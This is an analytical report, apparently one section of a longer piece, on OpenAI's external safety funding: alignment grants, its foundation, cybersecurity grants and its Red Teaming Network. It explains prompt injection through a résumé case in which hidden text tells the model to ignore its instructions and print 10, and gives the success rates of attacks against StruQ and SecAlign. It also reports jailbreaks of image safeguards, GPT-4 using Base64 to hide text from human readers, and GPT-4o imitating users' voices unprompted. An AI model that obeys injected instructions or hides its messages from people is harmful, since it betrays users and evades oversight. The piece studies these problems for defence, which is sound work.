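The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical usefulness and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101.

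It then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and they also worked on their "theory of change", an explanation of how the research would eventually make AI safer. A mathematician with a new theorem about learning, for example, would have to explain what a developer could do differently once it was proved. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals and funded 60, which was three in five of those shortlisted and at most 7.5 per cent of all applicants. The winners came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

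This process is slower than OpenAI's review of the mental-health proposals, but it wastes less of applicants' time because only those with a good chance write a full proposal. It also gives the institute considerable influence, since its staff help shape projects before the final decision and can continue to advise the researchers afterwards. Researchers in the Alignment Project therefore have some independence from OpenAI but less from the British government, which tests AI models and has its own views on which risks are serious.

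OpenAI says its gift did not influence the selection, and this is easy to believe. OpenAI joined after experts had reviewed the proposals, so it could not have affected the call, the criteria or the shortlist. Its £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects at the average grant of £450,000, and was nearly half of the £12 million that new partners added to the original fund.

This protects only the first round, because the organisers may later consider what would persuade a large donor to give again. There is no evidence that they have done so here.

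Some of the chosen projects differ greatly from OpenAI's own research. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a system without goals of its own has less reason to deceive anyone. OpenAI, by contrast, sells agents that act on a user's behalf. If LawZero's approach proved much safer, it would challenge OpenAI's products.

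Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules and incentives affect behaviour, to questions such as what an AI system should remember. For example, a developer might make a sales assistant forget each conversation so that it cannot learn which kind of flattery works on a particular customer. Forgetting would also make the assistant less useful, and the economists want to understand such trade-offs.

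Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Current optimisers can produce strong models, but researchers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If they do, developers might be able to steer training away from a simple but misaligned solution. The team has yet to show that the method works on models of a useful size.

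OpenAI argued that developers are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a great deal of computing power. It saw conceptual and theoretical work as a natural task for outsiders, partly because today's methods may not work on future systems. This makes a lot of sense, because theorists need little from OpenAI and so can easily stay independent of it. But the division of labour also leaves research on OpenAI's most powerful models to the company and the people it admits, and findings from that research are the most likely to affect release decisions.

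The Alignment Project had planned a second round of grants for the summer of 2026, but that became unlikely, so the 60 projects may have to find another funder when their money runs out. The UK AI Security Institute still expected to offer other grants to academics.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that paid many of the Fast Grants, did most of its safety research spending that outsiders can trace in 2024. That year, its superalignment grants and its gift to the AI Safety Fund made up nearly four-fifths of its giving.

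In October 2025 OpenAI changed its corporate structure, and the Foundation received a 26 per cent stake in the business. Its giving grew and moved to other causes. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of this must have been the $40.5 million that the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists for 208 community groups. A youth orchestra in Pittsburgh got $90,000 and planned to use it to look into apps, including one for recording rehearsals. The community grants must have left only about half a million dollars of the Foundation's 2025 giving for anything else, including safety research.

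Its promises for later years are much larger.

| Date | Announcement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion, with no time frame | Health and AI resilience |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion over the next year | All programmes |
| June 2026 | More than $130 million in grants, not yet final | AI resilience |
| October 2026 | $50 million to 163 named non-profits | Community services, arts and journalism |

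These figures overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. The Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, explained in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that the $1 billion includes early spending from the $25 billion. WTOP News reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) that the Foundation had set no date for spending the $25 billion.

AI resilience also covers much more than alignment research. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the programme, divides it into four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. An equal split of the $130 million would give model safety about $33 million, over three times the Fast Grants budget, but the Foundation has not said how it will divide the money. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote only that the Foundation was "working to finalize"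 the grants.

The OpenAI Foundation's model-safety work was at an early stage that summer. In August the Foundation was advertising for a "founding grantmaker" to find and investigate projects, in a job posting titled *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*. In early November none of the Foundation's ten latest headlines announced a model-safety grant. They covered subjects such as health data, smallholder farmers and city services.

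The OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars in the eight months to early December, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Some of this may have gone to safety researchers, but outsiders can't tell how much without a list of recipients. The next tax return that could show the amount will cover 2026.

The Foundation plans to pay for independent testing and basic safety research, but its grants will not be independent of OpenAI in the way the Alignment Project's are. The grantmaker makes recommendations to the Foundation's board, which also controls the company. Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, so a damaging finding about OpenAI's models could reduce the value of the fund that paid for it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to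 work at OpenAI, joined the board in September 2026 and is well able to judge technical proposals.

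## What did the cybersecurity grants produce?

OpenAI opened its Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023, before it announced the Fast Grants. The programme started with $1 million, a tenth of the Fast Grants budget, and had funded 28 projects by March 2025. The easiest to follow is a Berkeley laboratory's work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that a model reads. In 2026 OpenAI shifted the programme towards credits for using its own models.

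### A small fund for defenders

OpenAI offered the money in steps of $10,000, as cash, API credits or an equivalent, and considered applications as they arrived. It favoured practical tools and gave priority to applicants with a clear plan for sharing their results with the public. It would not fund offensive security. For example, a $30,000 project to build a free filter for phishing emails would have fitted the call well. Research into how convincing a phishing email AI could write probably would not have qualified, although the results might help people build such filters.

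OpenAI suggested 16 topics. Nearly all involved using AI to protect other systems, for example by sorting security alerts or repairing faulty code. Only one, on secure computing with the chips that run AI models, was clearly about protecting AI itself, and the list did not include prompt injection.

The programme drew more than 600 applications in its first year, according to OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024). OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports more than 1,000 applications and 28 funded projects by March 2025. At most 2.8 per cent of applications had therefore succeeded, slightly more than for the Fast Grants. OpenAI's undated *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* form mentions "thousands of applications" in previous rounds, so competition has probably grown since.

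OpenAI seems not to have published how much it spent on the 28 projects, or how it divided the awards between cash and credits. If it had spent exactly $1 million, the average award would have been about $36,000.

### What applicants agreed to

Under OpenAI's terms, applicants kept the intellectual property in their proposals. The terms did not specify who would own the results, and they gave OpenAI no right to review a paper before publication.

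Owning a proposal does little to protect the idea in it. Applicants also have to acknowledge on the form that OpenAI may develop or fund a similar or even identical project without them. Funders have good reason to ask for this, since several applicants may send them the same idea and their own staff may already be working on it. But OpenAI also sells security tools, so an applicant with a promising commercial idea takes a bigger risk in describing it to OpenAI than to a charity. OpenAI warned applicants not to send anything confidential.

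OpenAI could use recipients' names and descriptions of their projects in its promotional material. Without written approval, recipients could use OpenAI's name only to mention their award. Read literally, this would require a grantee to get permission before naming OpenAI in a paper about flaws in its models. OpenAI presumably wanted to prevent false claims of endorsement, but it could easily have written the clause more narrowly.

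Recipients had to cover OpenAI's losses if someone claimed that their work infringed another person's rights. OpenAI capped its liability for direct damages at the value of the grant or $50, whichever was greater, so an unsuccessful applicant could recover at most $50. OpenAI could also end the agreement immediately if it decided that a person's participation exposed anyone to a risk of liability or harm. That clause would matter more to a researcher about to publish a working attack on ChatGPT than to one building a phishing filter.

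### Who received the money

In June 2024 OpenAI named eight recipients. Three were working on ways to protect AI models and the data they handle, and the others were mostly using models as tools.

| Recipient | Project | Role of the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| David Wagner's laboratory, University of California, Berkeley | Defences against prompt injection | System to protect |
| Adam Breuer's laboratory, Dartmouth | Stopping attackers from reconstructing private training data | System to protect |
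| Mithril Security | Hiding users' data from an AI provider's own administrators | System to protect |
| CoGuard | Finding errors in software settings | Tool |
| Boston University | Finding and fixing flaws in code | Tool |
| University of California, Santa Cruz | Agents that respond to intruders in a computer network | Tool |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Automating simulated attacks | Tool |
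| Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro | Training and free software for investigators, journalists and students | Tool |

CoGuard, a Canadian start-up, works on misconfiguration, meaning wrong or missing settings in otherwise sound software. For example, a company might leave its customer database open to anyone on the internet because nobody set a password. CoGuard keeps a large set of rules for spotting such mistakes and used the grant to study whether OpenAI's models could write new rules and maintain the old ones.

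CoGuard won its place in December 2023 and received the money in February, according to BetaKit's *CoGuard received funding from OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program*. Co-founder Albert Heinle would not disclose the amount. He said the idea "turned out to be successful", but outsiders can't judge that without knowing how many of the model's rules were wrong. A wrong rule could do real damage if it marked a company's open database as safe.

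The MIT project shows how hard it is to exclude offensive work. Its researchers studied how well AI agents do in capture-the-flag contests, in which players look for security holes. Attackers need the same skill, so OpenAI evidently judged projects by their purpose more than by their methods.

### A defence against prompt injection

The Berkeley researchers give the example of an employer who asks a model to score job applicants' résumés. One applicant adds a line in tiny print telling the model to ignore its instructions and print 10. The model receives the employer's request and the résumé as a single text, so it may well follow the applicant's instruction.

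In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the employer's instructions separate from the résumé. In their system, an ordinary program first puts special markers between them and deletes any copies of these markers from the résumé, so that an applicant cannot forge them. The program has to repeat the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one marker can create another. If the marker were "cat", an attacker could write "cacatt", and a single deletion would leave "cat".

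The markers don't help unless the model acts on them, so the researchers also retrained it. They left half the training examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example included data to work on, they added an extra instruction to the data and kept the answer to the original request as the correct one. Some of these examples also had a fake answer before the extra instruction, a trick that makes a model act as if it had finished the first task and should start another.

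The researchers tested the result on two small models whose developers had published them in full, Llama from Meta and Mistral from the French company of the same name. They took 208 tasks, hid in each an order to print "Hacked!", and counted how often the model did so.

| Attack | Llama | Llama with StruQ | Mistral | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
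| Fake answer followed by a new instruction | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Wording that another AI model keeps refining | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimised using the model's internal calculations | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ stopped nearly all the attacks that people had written by hand and left the models' ordinary answers about as good as before. It did much worse against the automated attacks. The strongest of these needs about 256,000 queries for each task and access to the model's internals, so someone attacking ChatGPT from outside could not use it directly. Still, a defence that fails more than half the time against a determined attacker is not enough for a model that can read a company's email and send replies.

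Chen and colleagues thanked OpenAI and eight other funders, including the US National Science Foundation and Google, but did not name the grant programme. OpenAI's money probably came from the programme, since OpenAI listed Wagner's laboratory as a recipient four months after the first version of the paper. But the group had already developed another defence against prompt injection in 2023, and with its other funders it might well have built StruQ without OpenAI. API credits could have paid for GPT‑4 to grade the models' ordinary answers, but not for retraining Llama and Mistral.

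Several months after the first version of StruQ, OpenAI's researchers proposed a similar approach called the "instruction hierarchy", which trains a model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's over anything it reads in a document. OpenAI then used it in GPT‑4o mini, a small model released in 2024. Chen and colleagues consider the instruction hierarchy a generalisation of StruQ. OpenAI had said it was working with the laboratory to make models more trustworthy, so the grant may have helped the idea spread, but OpenAI's researchers could also have come up with it on their own.

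### How the defence has held up

The Berkeley group soon exposed weaknesses in its own StruQ method, which trains a model on the answer it should give but not on the one it should avoid. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) shows the model both answers and trains it to prefer the one it should give. In the résumé example, the model would see an honest score alongside the applicant's 10.

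They tested both defences on newer versions of Mistral and Llama. The strongest automated attacks beat StruQ 27 per cent of the time on one model and 45 per cent on the other, compared with 1 and 8 per cent for SecAlign. StruQ also made the newer Llama much less useful on a larger set of tasks, a drop that had not shown up in the original tests.

Tests by other researchers produced worse results for the whole approach. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 defences, including StruQ, and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of its main contributors, Chawin Sitawarin, had helped design StruQ.

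Researchers found a different problem with SecAlign when they tried it on agents. A model trained with SecAlign could return nothing when asked to read a landlord's notices and adjust a rent payment. The training had always placed the hidden instruction at the end of the text, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it came from the user. On one set of office tasks, SecAlign cut the success rate of a large Llama model from 59.8 to 6.2 per cent.

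Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, largely fixed this by placing about half of the training attacks at the beginning of the text and using the model's own answers as examples. The defended model succeeded at web-browsing tasks 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent without the defence. But an attack optimised against the large model still worked 47 per cent of the time. In the revised paper, which cites work from 2026, the researchers write that prompt injection "is not solved".

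Neither SecAlign nor Meta-SecAlign credits OpenAI. Both list support from a partnership between Meta and Berkeley, among other sources, so one of OpenAI's competitors helped pay for the follow-up work. StruQ's training method has not held up well, but the later defences kept its separation of instructions from data. Helping to fund that idea was a good use of a grant that may have been only tens of thousands of dollars.

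### Is it safety research?

StruQ is clearly safety research, because it concerns how an AI system can fail and how to prevent that. CoGuard's project is harder to classify, because its researchers wanted better rules for software settings and used a model to write them, much as they might have used any other program.

There is a reasonable case for counting such work as safety work. AI can help attackers find weaknesses faster, and a hospital that has repaired its software is safer whichever company's model the attackers use. OpenAI can train its own models to refuse a hacker's request, but it can't control what a competitor's model does.

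Research with tools can also reveal what the tools can do. The Boston University group wants models to get better at finding and repairing flaws in code. To measure progress, it might give a model 100 programs with known flaws and count how many of the flaws it finds. Defenders would learn from the count how far to trust the model, and OpenAI would learn how much it might help an attacker. One of the programme's original aims was to develop ways to measure such abilities.

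One objection is that much of this is ordinary product development. CoGuard sells software, and if OpenAI's models improve that software, OpenAI gains a customer. The research may also make models more capable without making them safer. OpenAI's first suggestion in 2023 was to collect data from defenders to train security agents, and its application form asks people to show where current models fall short. A collection of flaws and their fixes could teach a model to repair code, but also to find new flaws in other people's code.

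A project should count as safety research if people can learn something from it about a model's risks or limits, even if they never use the tool. Not everything in the programme meets that standard. The Boston work could, and CoGuard's would come closer if the company published the model's error rate.

### From research grants to credits

In March 2025 OpenAI set five priorities for new applications. Three involved using AI for defence: repairing software, detecting sophisticated intruders and making AI work more reliably with security tools. The other two concerned AI's own weaknesses, such as models that reveal private training data and agents that attackers can trick. OpenAI also introduced microgrants, small awards of API credits for quickly testing ideas.

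The $10 million in credits that OpenAI promised in February 2026 was a much larger sum but left less room for untested ideas. OpenAI wanted it to go to teams that had already found and fixed flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure. A doctoral student with no record could have applied for a microgrant in 2025 but would have struggled to meet these conditions. The first recipients were four security companies, Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

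OpenAI was also starting to give trusted users access to more powerful models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the difficulty with the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from the code's owner or from someone planning to break into it. Refusing everyone frustrates defenders, so OpenAI decided to consider who was asking.

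This grew into Daybreak, a service for approved defenders that OpenAI launched in May 2026. Since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's mainline models for common defensive tasks, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models for more sensitive work. In a post that CyberScoop quotes, OpenAI had argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It still approves each organisation, though, which seems unavoidable if the stronger models are as useful to attackers as OpenAI believes.

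In September OpenAI pledged $1 billion, a thousand times the original research fund, to help defenders of essential services use Daybreak. Recipients include water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks, charities and open-source projects, starting in the United States. The sum covers subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes the pledge as credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months.

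The comparison with the 2023 fund makes the new pledge look better than it is, because OpenAI could pay the earlier grants in cash, which a laboratory can spend on salaries. The new pledge is in credits, which cost OpenAI nothing until someone uses them, and a small utility may have no one free to use them. OpenAI seems to recognise this problem. It is running a pilot with an organisation that shares security information among American public bodies, to train staff and help them decide which of the model's findings to act on first.

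Daybreak may prevent more harm than any of the 28 research projects. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had already offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and other help. Their staff used this help to find flaws and test repairs while keeping the water running, according to Help Net Security. But a utility making repairs has no reason to write a paper about how the model behaved, and it may not want to disclose where the flaws were. OpenAI's application form still offers a choice between a full research grant and credits alone, although all the new funding it announced for the programme in 2026 was in credits.

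## How does the Red Teaming Network work, and what may its members say?

OpenAI offers projects to the outside experts in its Red Teaming Network, whereas recipients of its cybersecurity grants proposed their own. The experts usually work under a non-disclosure agreement, so the public learns about their findings mainly from OpenAI's system cards.

### The first outside testers

OpenAI first asked outside experts to probe a model in early 2022, while preparing its image generator, DALL·E 2. The testers found that people could get round the block on sexual images by asking for innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues explained in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024), a white paper by the company's staff.

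For GPT‑4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and whether the model might act on its own or seek power. The testers found that GPT‑4 could read and write Base64, a common way of turning data into letters and digits. Any computer can decode Base64, but a person skimming the text would see gibberish. In response, OpenAI created tests of whether one model could encrypt or compress a message for another to decode.

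### The open call

OpenAI announced the network in September 2023. Until then it had recruited testers separately before major launches, and it now wanted people it could call on at any stage of a model's development. It listed 26 fields of expertise, including chemistry, law, child safety, anthropology and linguistics. Applicants didn't need experience with AI.

OpenAI looked for proven expertise, enthusiasm for AI safety and a wide mix of countries and backgrounds, and it favoured people who spoke more than one language. It also wanted members without conflicts of interest. That is difficult for experts, because the best person to test a model's legal advice, for example, may well be building a legal chatbot. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged a year later that testers often have research interests or other stakes of their own.

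Members could give as little as five hours a year. OpenAI promised to pay for time on projects but named no hourly rate in its call for applications. Even at $200 an hour, ten hours would earn a member only $2,000 a year, so most members would not depend on the money. They might care more about seeing new models early or being invited again. OpenAI chooses whom to invite to each project and told members not to expect to test every model. If the invitations stop, a member can't easily tell whether OpenAI disliked her criticism or needed other expertise.

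Some of the work is unpleasant, because someone who checks whether a model will encourage self-harm has to write the requests and read the answers. Ahmad and colleagues warned of psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups, and recommended mental-health support, fair pay and informed consent.

Applications closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI said it might reopen them "in the near future", but its page for the network still described them as closed in November 2026. It may have added members privately since applications closed. OpenAI does keep lists of testers it trusts. For a public bounty in April 2026, it planned to invite "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and consider new applicants, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

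### How a campaign works

Lama Ahmad, the white paper's first author, led OpenAI's red teaming and its work with outside assessors in March 2024, according to OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems*. To illustrate the steps she and her colleagues describe, suppose OpenAI wants to know whether a new model gives safe advice about medicines.

OpenAI's staff first decide who should test the model by asking what the risk is, who might be harmed and who or what would cause the harm. In this case, patients might take a dangerous combination of medicines because the model failed to warn them. The staff invite a pharmacist from Brazil, who can test the model in Portuguese as well as English. She may widen the search by pointing out, for instance, that many of her customers also take herbal remedies. But she is there only because OpenAI had already decided to test for risks with medicines. If nobody on the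 staff thinks of a risk, OpenAI may not invite anyone who would recognise it.

OpenAI then chooses which version of the model she gets.

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do before OpenAI restricts it | Hard to use and unlike the eventual product |
| Model with some safeguards | Whether it refuses harmful requests | Still unlike the eventual product |
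| Model with safeguards inside and around it | Whether the surrounding filters work | May lack the monitoring that catches abusive users |
| Released product | How all the safeguards work together | The public is already using it |

If the pharmacist tests an early version, she may spend her time on mistakes that later training would have removed, but testing a late one leaves OpenAI less time to fix what she finds. A campaign can reduce this problem by using several versions. None of the four versions lets testers examine the model's internal workings. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deeper access might help with other kinds of risk assessment, but consider these versions good enough for judging the risks of a release.

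The pharmacist's instructions describe the model and its safeguards, in as much detail as OpenAI is willing to reveal. If OpenAI is looking for new risks, it may tell her to explore freely. If it wants to check a particular safeguard, it would give her specific scenarios to test. She might work in an ordinary chat window, as patients would, or on a platform that shows several answers to the same question side by side. Testers who can program may prefer the API, which lets them send hundreds of questions automatically.

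Suppose the model wrongly tells the pharmacist that a blood thinner and a common painkiller are safe together. She records her question, the answer, the subject and how serious she considers the mistake. She also explains her judgment, because the staff who read the report may know nothing about blood thinners. They then have to decide whether the answer breaks any of OpenAI's policies. If no policy applies, they can write a new one or change how they want the model to behave. The pharmacist can recommend a warning in every such answer, but the staff make the decision.

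Her report covers one conversation about one pair of medicines. OpenAI might turn it into a repeatable test by having another model write 500 questions about other dangerous pairs, then using a grading model to check each answer for a warning. It did something similar for DALL·E 3 after testers found gaps in the system's safeguards against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. GPT‑4 generated more requests from the testers' examples, and a classifier based on GPT‑4 checked whether the system refused them or rewrote them safely. This is much cheaper than hiring the testers again, but if GPT‑4 can't identify why a request is harmful, it may both write poor variations and approve bad answers.

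### From an imitated voice to a safeguard

OpenAI's 2024 model GPT‑4o could listen and speak as well as read and write. More than 100 outside testers tried it between early March and late June. They spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The card lists the same 26 fields of expertise for them, in the same order, as OpenAI's open call, so OpenAI probably recruited many of them through the network.

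Ten people first tested an early model that could handle only one question and answer at a time. Thirty then tested a version that also accepted images and had some safeguards. After OpenAI improved those safeguards, 65 people tested the model again. In the last phase, 65 people talked to near-final models through the iPhone app. These groups add up to 170, but some testers probably took part more than once.

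In rare cases, the model replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. This is less dangerous than deliberate imitation, which could help a fraudster impersonate someone, but most users would find it disturbing.

OpenAI created a few preset voices with actors and trained the model to use only those. It also built a classifier that checks each reply's audio as the model produces it and blocks the reply if the voice is wrong. OpenAI tested the classifier on recordings of people, of other preset voices and of replies in which the model had copied a voice it heard.

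The classifier's recall, the share of wrong voices it caught, was 1.0. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English. If 100 replies used a wrong voice, it would therefore catch all 100 and raise about four false alarms:

precision = 100 / (100 + 4) ≈ 0.96

In other languages the precision was 0.95, which means about five false alarms. OpenAI accepted that it would cut off some conversations unnecessarily.

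Ahmad and colleagues count the imitated voice among the new risks that red teaming has revealed, and the case is a good argument for letting many different people talk to a model before release. The evidence that OpenAI solved the problem is weaker, because OpenAI built both the classifier and the test and didn't report how many recordings it used. It also claimed to catch every "meaningful" deviation from the preset voice without explaining what counted as meaningful.

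OpenAI's answer to another finding was less satisfactory. Testers got GPT‑4o to repeat conspiracy theories aloud, and worried that false information would be more convincing in speech than in writing, especially in an emotional voice. OpenAI pointed to its research on persuasion, which included a survey of more than 3,800 people about their political preferences. Conversations with the model's voice shifted opinions only 65 per cent as much as conversations with a person did. But this compares an artificial voice with a human one, so it doesn't show whether falsehoods are more convincing when spoken than when written.

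### The network's later work

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) credits the Red Teaming Network by name. OpenAI chose 16 members to try to get past the safeguards. All of them had doctorates relevant to biosafety and had taken part in earlier biological campaigns.

They made 179 submissions. They considered 110 unsafe and flagged the other 69 for review, including 25 in which the model seemed too cautious. Only 16 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. For each, OpenAI either fixed the problem before release or judged the content acceptable, but it did not publish how many it fixed.

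The drop from 110 to 16 shows that OpenAI made the final decisions. The testers could call an answer unsafe, but OpenAI set the threshold and could still allow an answer that exceeded it. The drop doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored its experts, who may have reported many minor lapses.

OpenAI also reused difficult prompts from its biosafety specialists to test the model without its surrounding filters. The model responded safely to 87.9 per cent of them, compared with 77.9 per cent for the earlier o4-mini. Other members of the network, with no background in biosafety, tested the design of an uplift study before OpenAI ran it on contractors. The study found no large benefit from using the agent, though it was too small to rule out a modest one.

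The testers also helped OpenAI check whether it would catch real offenders. For two days, OpenAI ran their conversations through its system for detecting misuse. Every active tester ended up in the queue for high-risk cases, and OpenAI's staff banned their accounts.

Network members also tested Sora 2, a video generator from September 2025, and OpenAI adjusted its filters and lists of blocked terms in response. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) gives results for thousands of prompts collected through red teaming. The safeguards stopped 99.7 per cent of unsafe videos about self-harm but also blocked 5.4 per cent of harmless ones. For violence and gore, they stopped 95.1 per cent of unsafe videos and blocked 3 per cent of harmless ones.

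The network's role in 2026 is less clear. OpenAI ran campaigns in which outsiders tested GPT‑5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, and it credited "expert humans and external testers" with helping to find gaps in GPT‑5.6's safeguards. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions external jailbreak testing and human red teaming but not the network. Network members may have done some of this work, but OpenAI also hires specialist organisations.

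### What automated testing leaves to people

A person can write only a limited number of prompts in five hours, so OpenAI increasingly uses AI models to attack other models. These automated attackers tend either to repeat a few successful attacks or to invent new ones that fail. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which OpenAI published on the same day as the white paper, proposes a way to fix this.

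In OpenAI's method, one model suggests goals and ways to recognise success. Researchers then train a second model to achieve those goals, rewarding it both for succeeding and for trying something different from its earlier attempts. The goals can be harmless, and in one example the second model has to make an AI urge its user to exercise daily. Outsiders who can insert health advice might also be able to insert something harmful.

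By 2026 OpenAI was using this kind of testing on a large scale. For GPT‑5.6, it spent more than 700,000 chip-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. OpenAI used automated attackers to train GPT‑6 Astra as well as to test it. It generated half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests with an attacker it had kept out of training, so that Astra could not do well merely by learning one attacker's patterns.

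Automation reduces the need for people to repeat known attacks, but someone still has to decide what counts as a failure. An automated attacker trained to extract illegal advice would probably have missed GPT‑4o's imitation of voices, because its reward would have depended only on the advice. People also have to judge difficult answers. If a model proposes a laboratory procedure, only a specialist may be able to tell whether it would work. OpenAI may therefore rely more on small groups like the 16 biosafety specialists as models improve. Larger and more varied groups should remain useful when a model gains a new ability, as GPT‑4o did with speech.

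### What members may say

OpenAI warned applicants that a project could remain confidential indefinitely. Joining the network doesn't stop members from publishing their own research. A linguist could publish a study of how well the public version of ChatGPT handles Swahili, but she would probably need permission to describe how well an unreleased model she had tested handles it.

OpenAI told applicants that it had published "many" of its red-teaming findings, a wording that leaves it free to choose which findings to publish. In the GPT‑4o card, OpenAI quotes a tester who found the model's grasp of quantum physics "useful for a more intelligent brainstorming partner". Readers can't tell from this quote whether any of the 100 or so other testers thought the model wasn't ready for release.

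The main objection to the network's independence is that OpenAI controls so much of the process. It picks the testers, sets the first priorities, chooses which version of the model they test, decides which answers break its rules and publishes the results. Ahmad and colleagues still list "independent assessment" among the purposes of external red teaming, because outside experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. This is partly true, since a biologist with a university job has little reason to call a dangerous answer safe. But her honesty doesn't help the public if OpenAI never asks her about a risk or leaves her assessment out of the system card.

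OpenAI defends confidentiality mainly on the grounds that a published jailbreak could help people misuse the model. It withheld details of the prompt-injection attacks that testers tried on ChatGPT agent to avoid giving future attackers a "roadmap". Testers could also use what they learn from early access to get ahead of rivals in research or business, though an NDA at least stops them from publishing first.

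These reasons justify some secrecy, but not keeping everything confidential indefinitely. A jailbreak loses much of its danger once OpenAI has fixed it, although it may still work on other companies' models. Early knowledge of a model is worth little once everyone can use it. Neither reason applies to a member's pay, her hours or her opinion of how OpenAI treated her findings. OpenAI did not specify in the call whether its NDA covers these. A narrower agreement could protect dangerous details and explicitly allow members to talk about the rest.

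Members don't get a vote on release either. OpenAI invited them to "inform" its risk assessment. The changes to DALL·E 2, GPT‑4o and ChatGPT agent are good evidence that testers can improve a product before launch, but OpenAI decides when the improvements are sufficient. To its credit, the company described the network as a complement to third-party audits, not a replacement. Ahmad and colleagues went further and wrote that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds", which would give people outside OpenAI part of the decision.

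### How much a clean result proves

Testers can prove that a model has a fault, but they can't prove that it has none. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 conversations, and testers hold 5,000 conversations with it. If they behaved like ordinary users, their chance of missing the fault entirely would be:

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61

They would probably find nothing. Yet if the public then held 10 million conversations a day with the model, it would give about 1,000 dangerous answers. Real testers do better because they deliberately try to get dangerous answers, but people who attack the model after its release do the same and have far more time.

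Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed recent industry exercises and research, and argued that it remains unclear what AI red teaming means. They accepted that companies may use it effectively in private, but concluded that presenting it as a solution to every possible risk comes close to "security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them much. In its 2023 call, OpenAI had already acknowledged that "red teaming" had come to cover a broad range of methods, and said it was working on clearer terms to avoid giving "false assurances".

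Other critics think red teamers often test the wrong thing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that they focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, similarly recommends imitating real attacks on complete systems. A model that behaves well in a chat window might still leak patients' records after a hospital connects it to a database. By this standard, the last phase of the GPT‑4o campaign was more informative than the first, because the testers used the actual app.

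Even a realistic test may be too short. During early trials of GPT‑4o, some people seemed to be growing attached to the model, and one told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered the remark harmless but said it needed to study how such attachments develop over longer periods. Testers could hardly do that in a campaign of less than four months.

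## What do contracted and government testers see, and what may they report?

Testing organisations have more freedom than members of the Red Teaming Network, and some publish reports under their own names. OpenAI has shown them more over time, first early versions of its models and later the models' reasoning and some of the company's internal systems. But they still need OpenAI's permission to publish the most revealing material.

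### Who tests what

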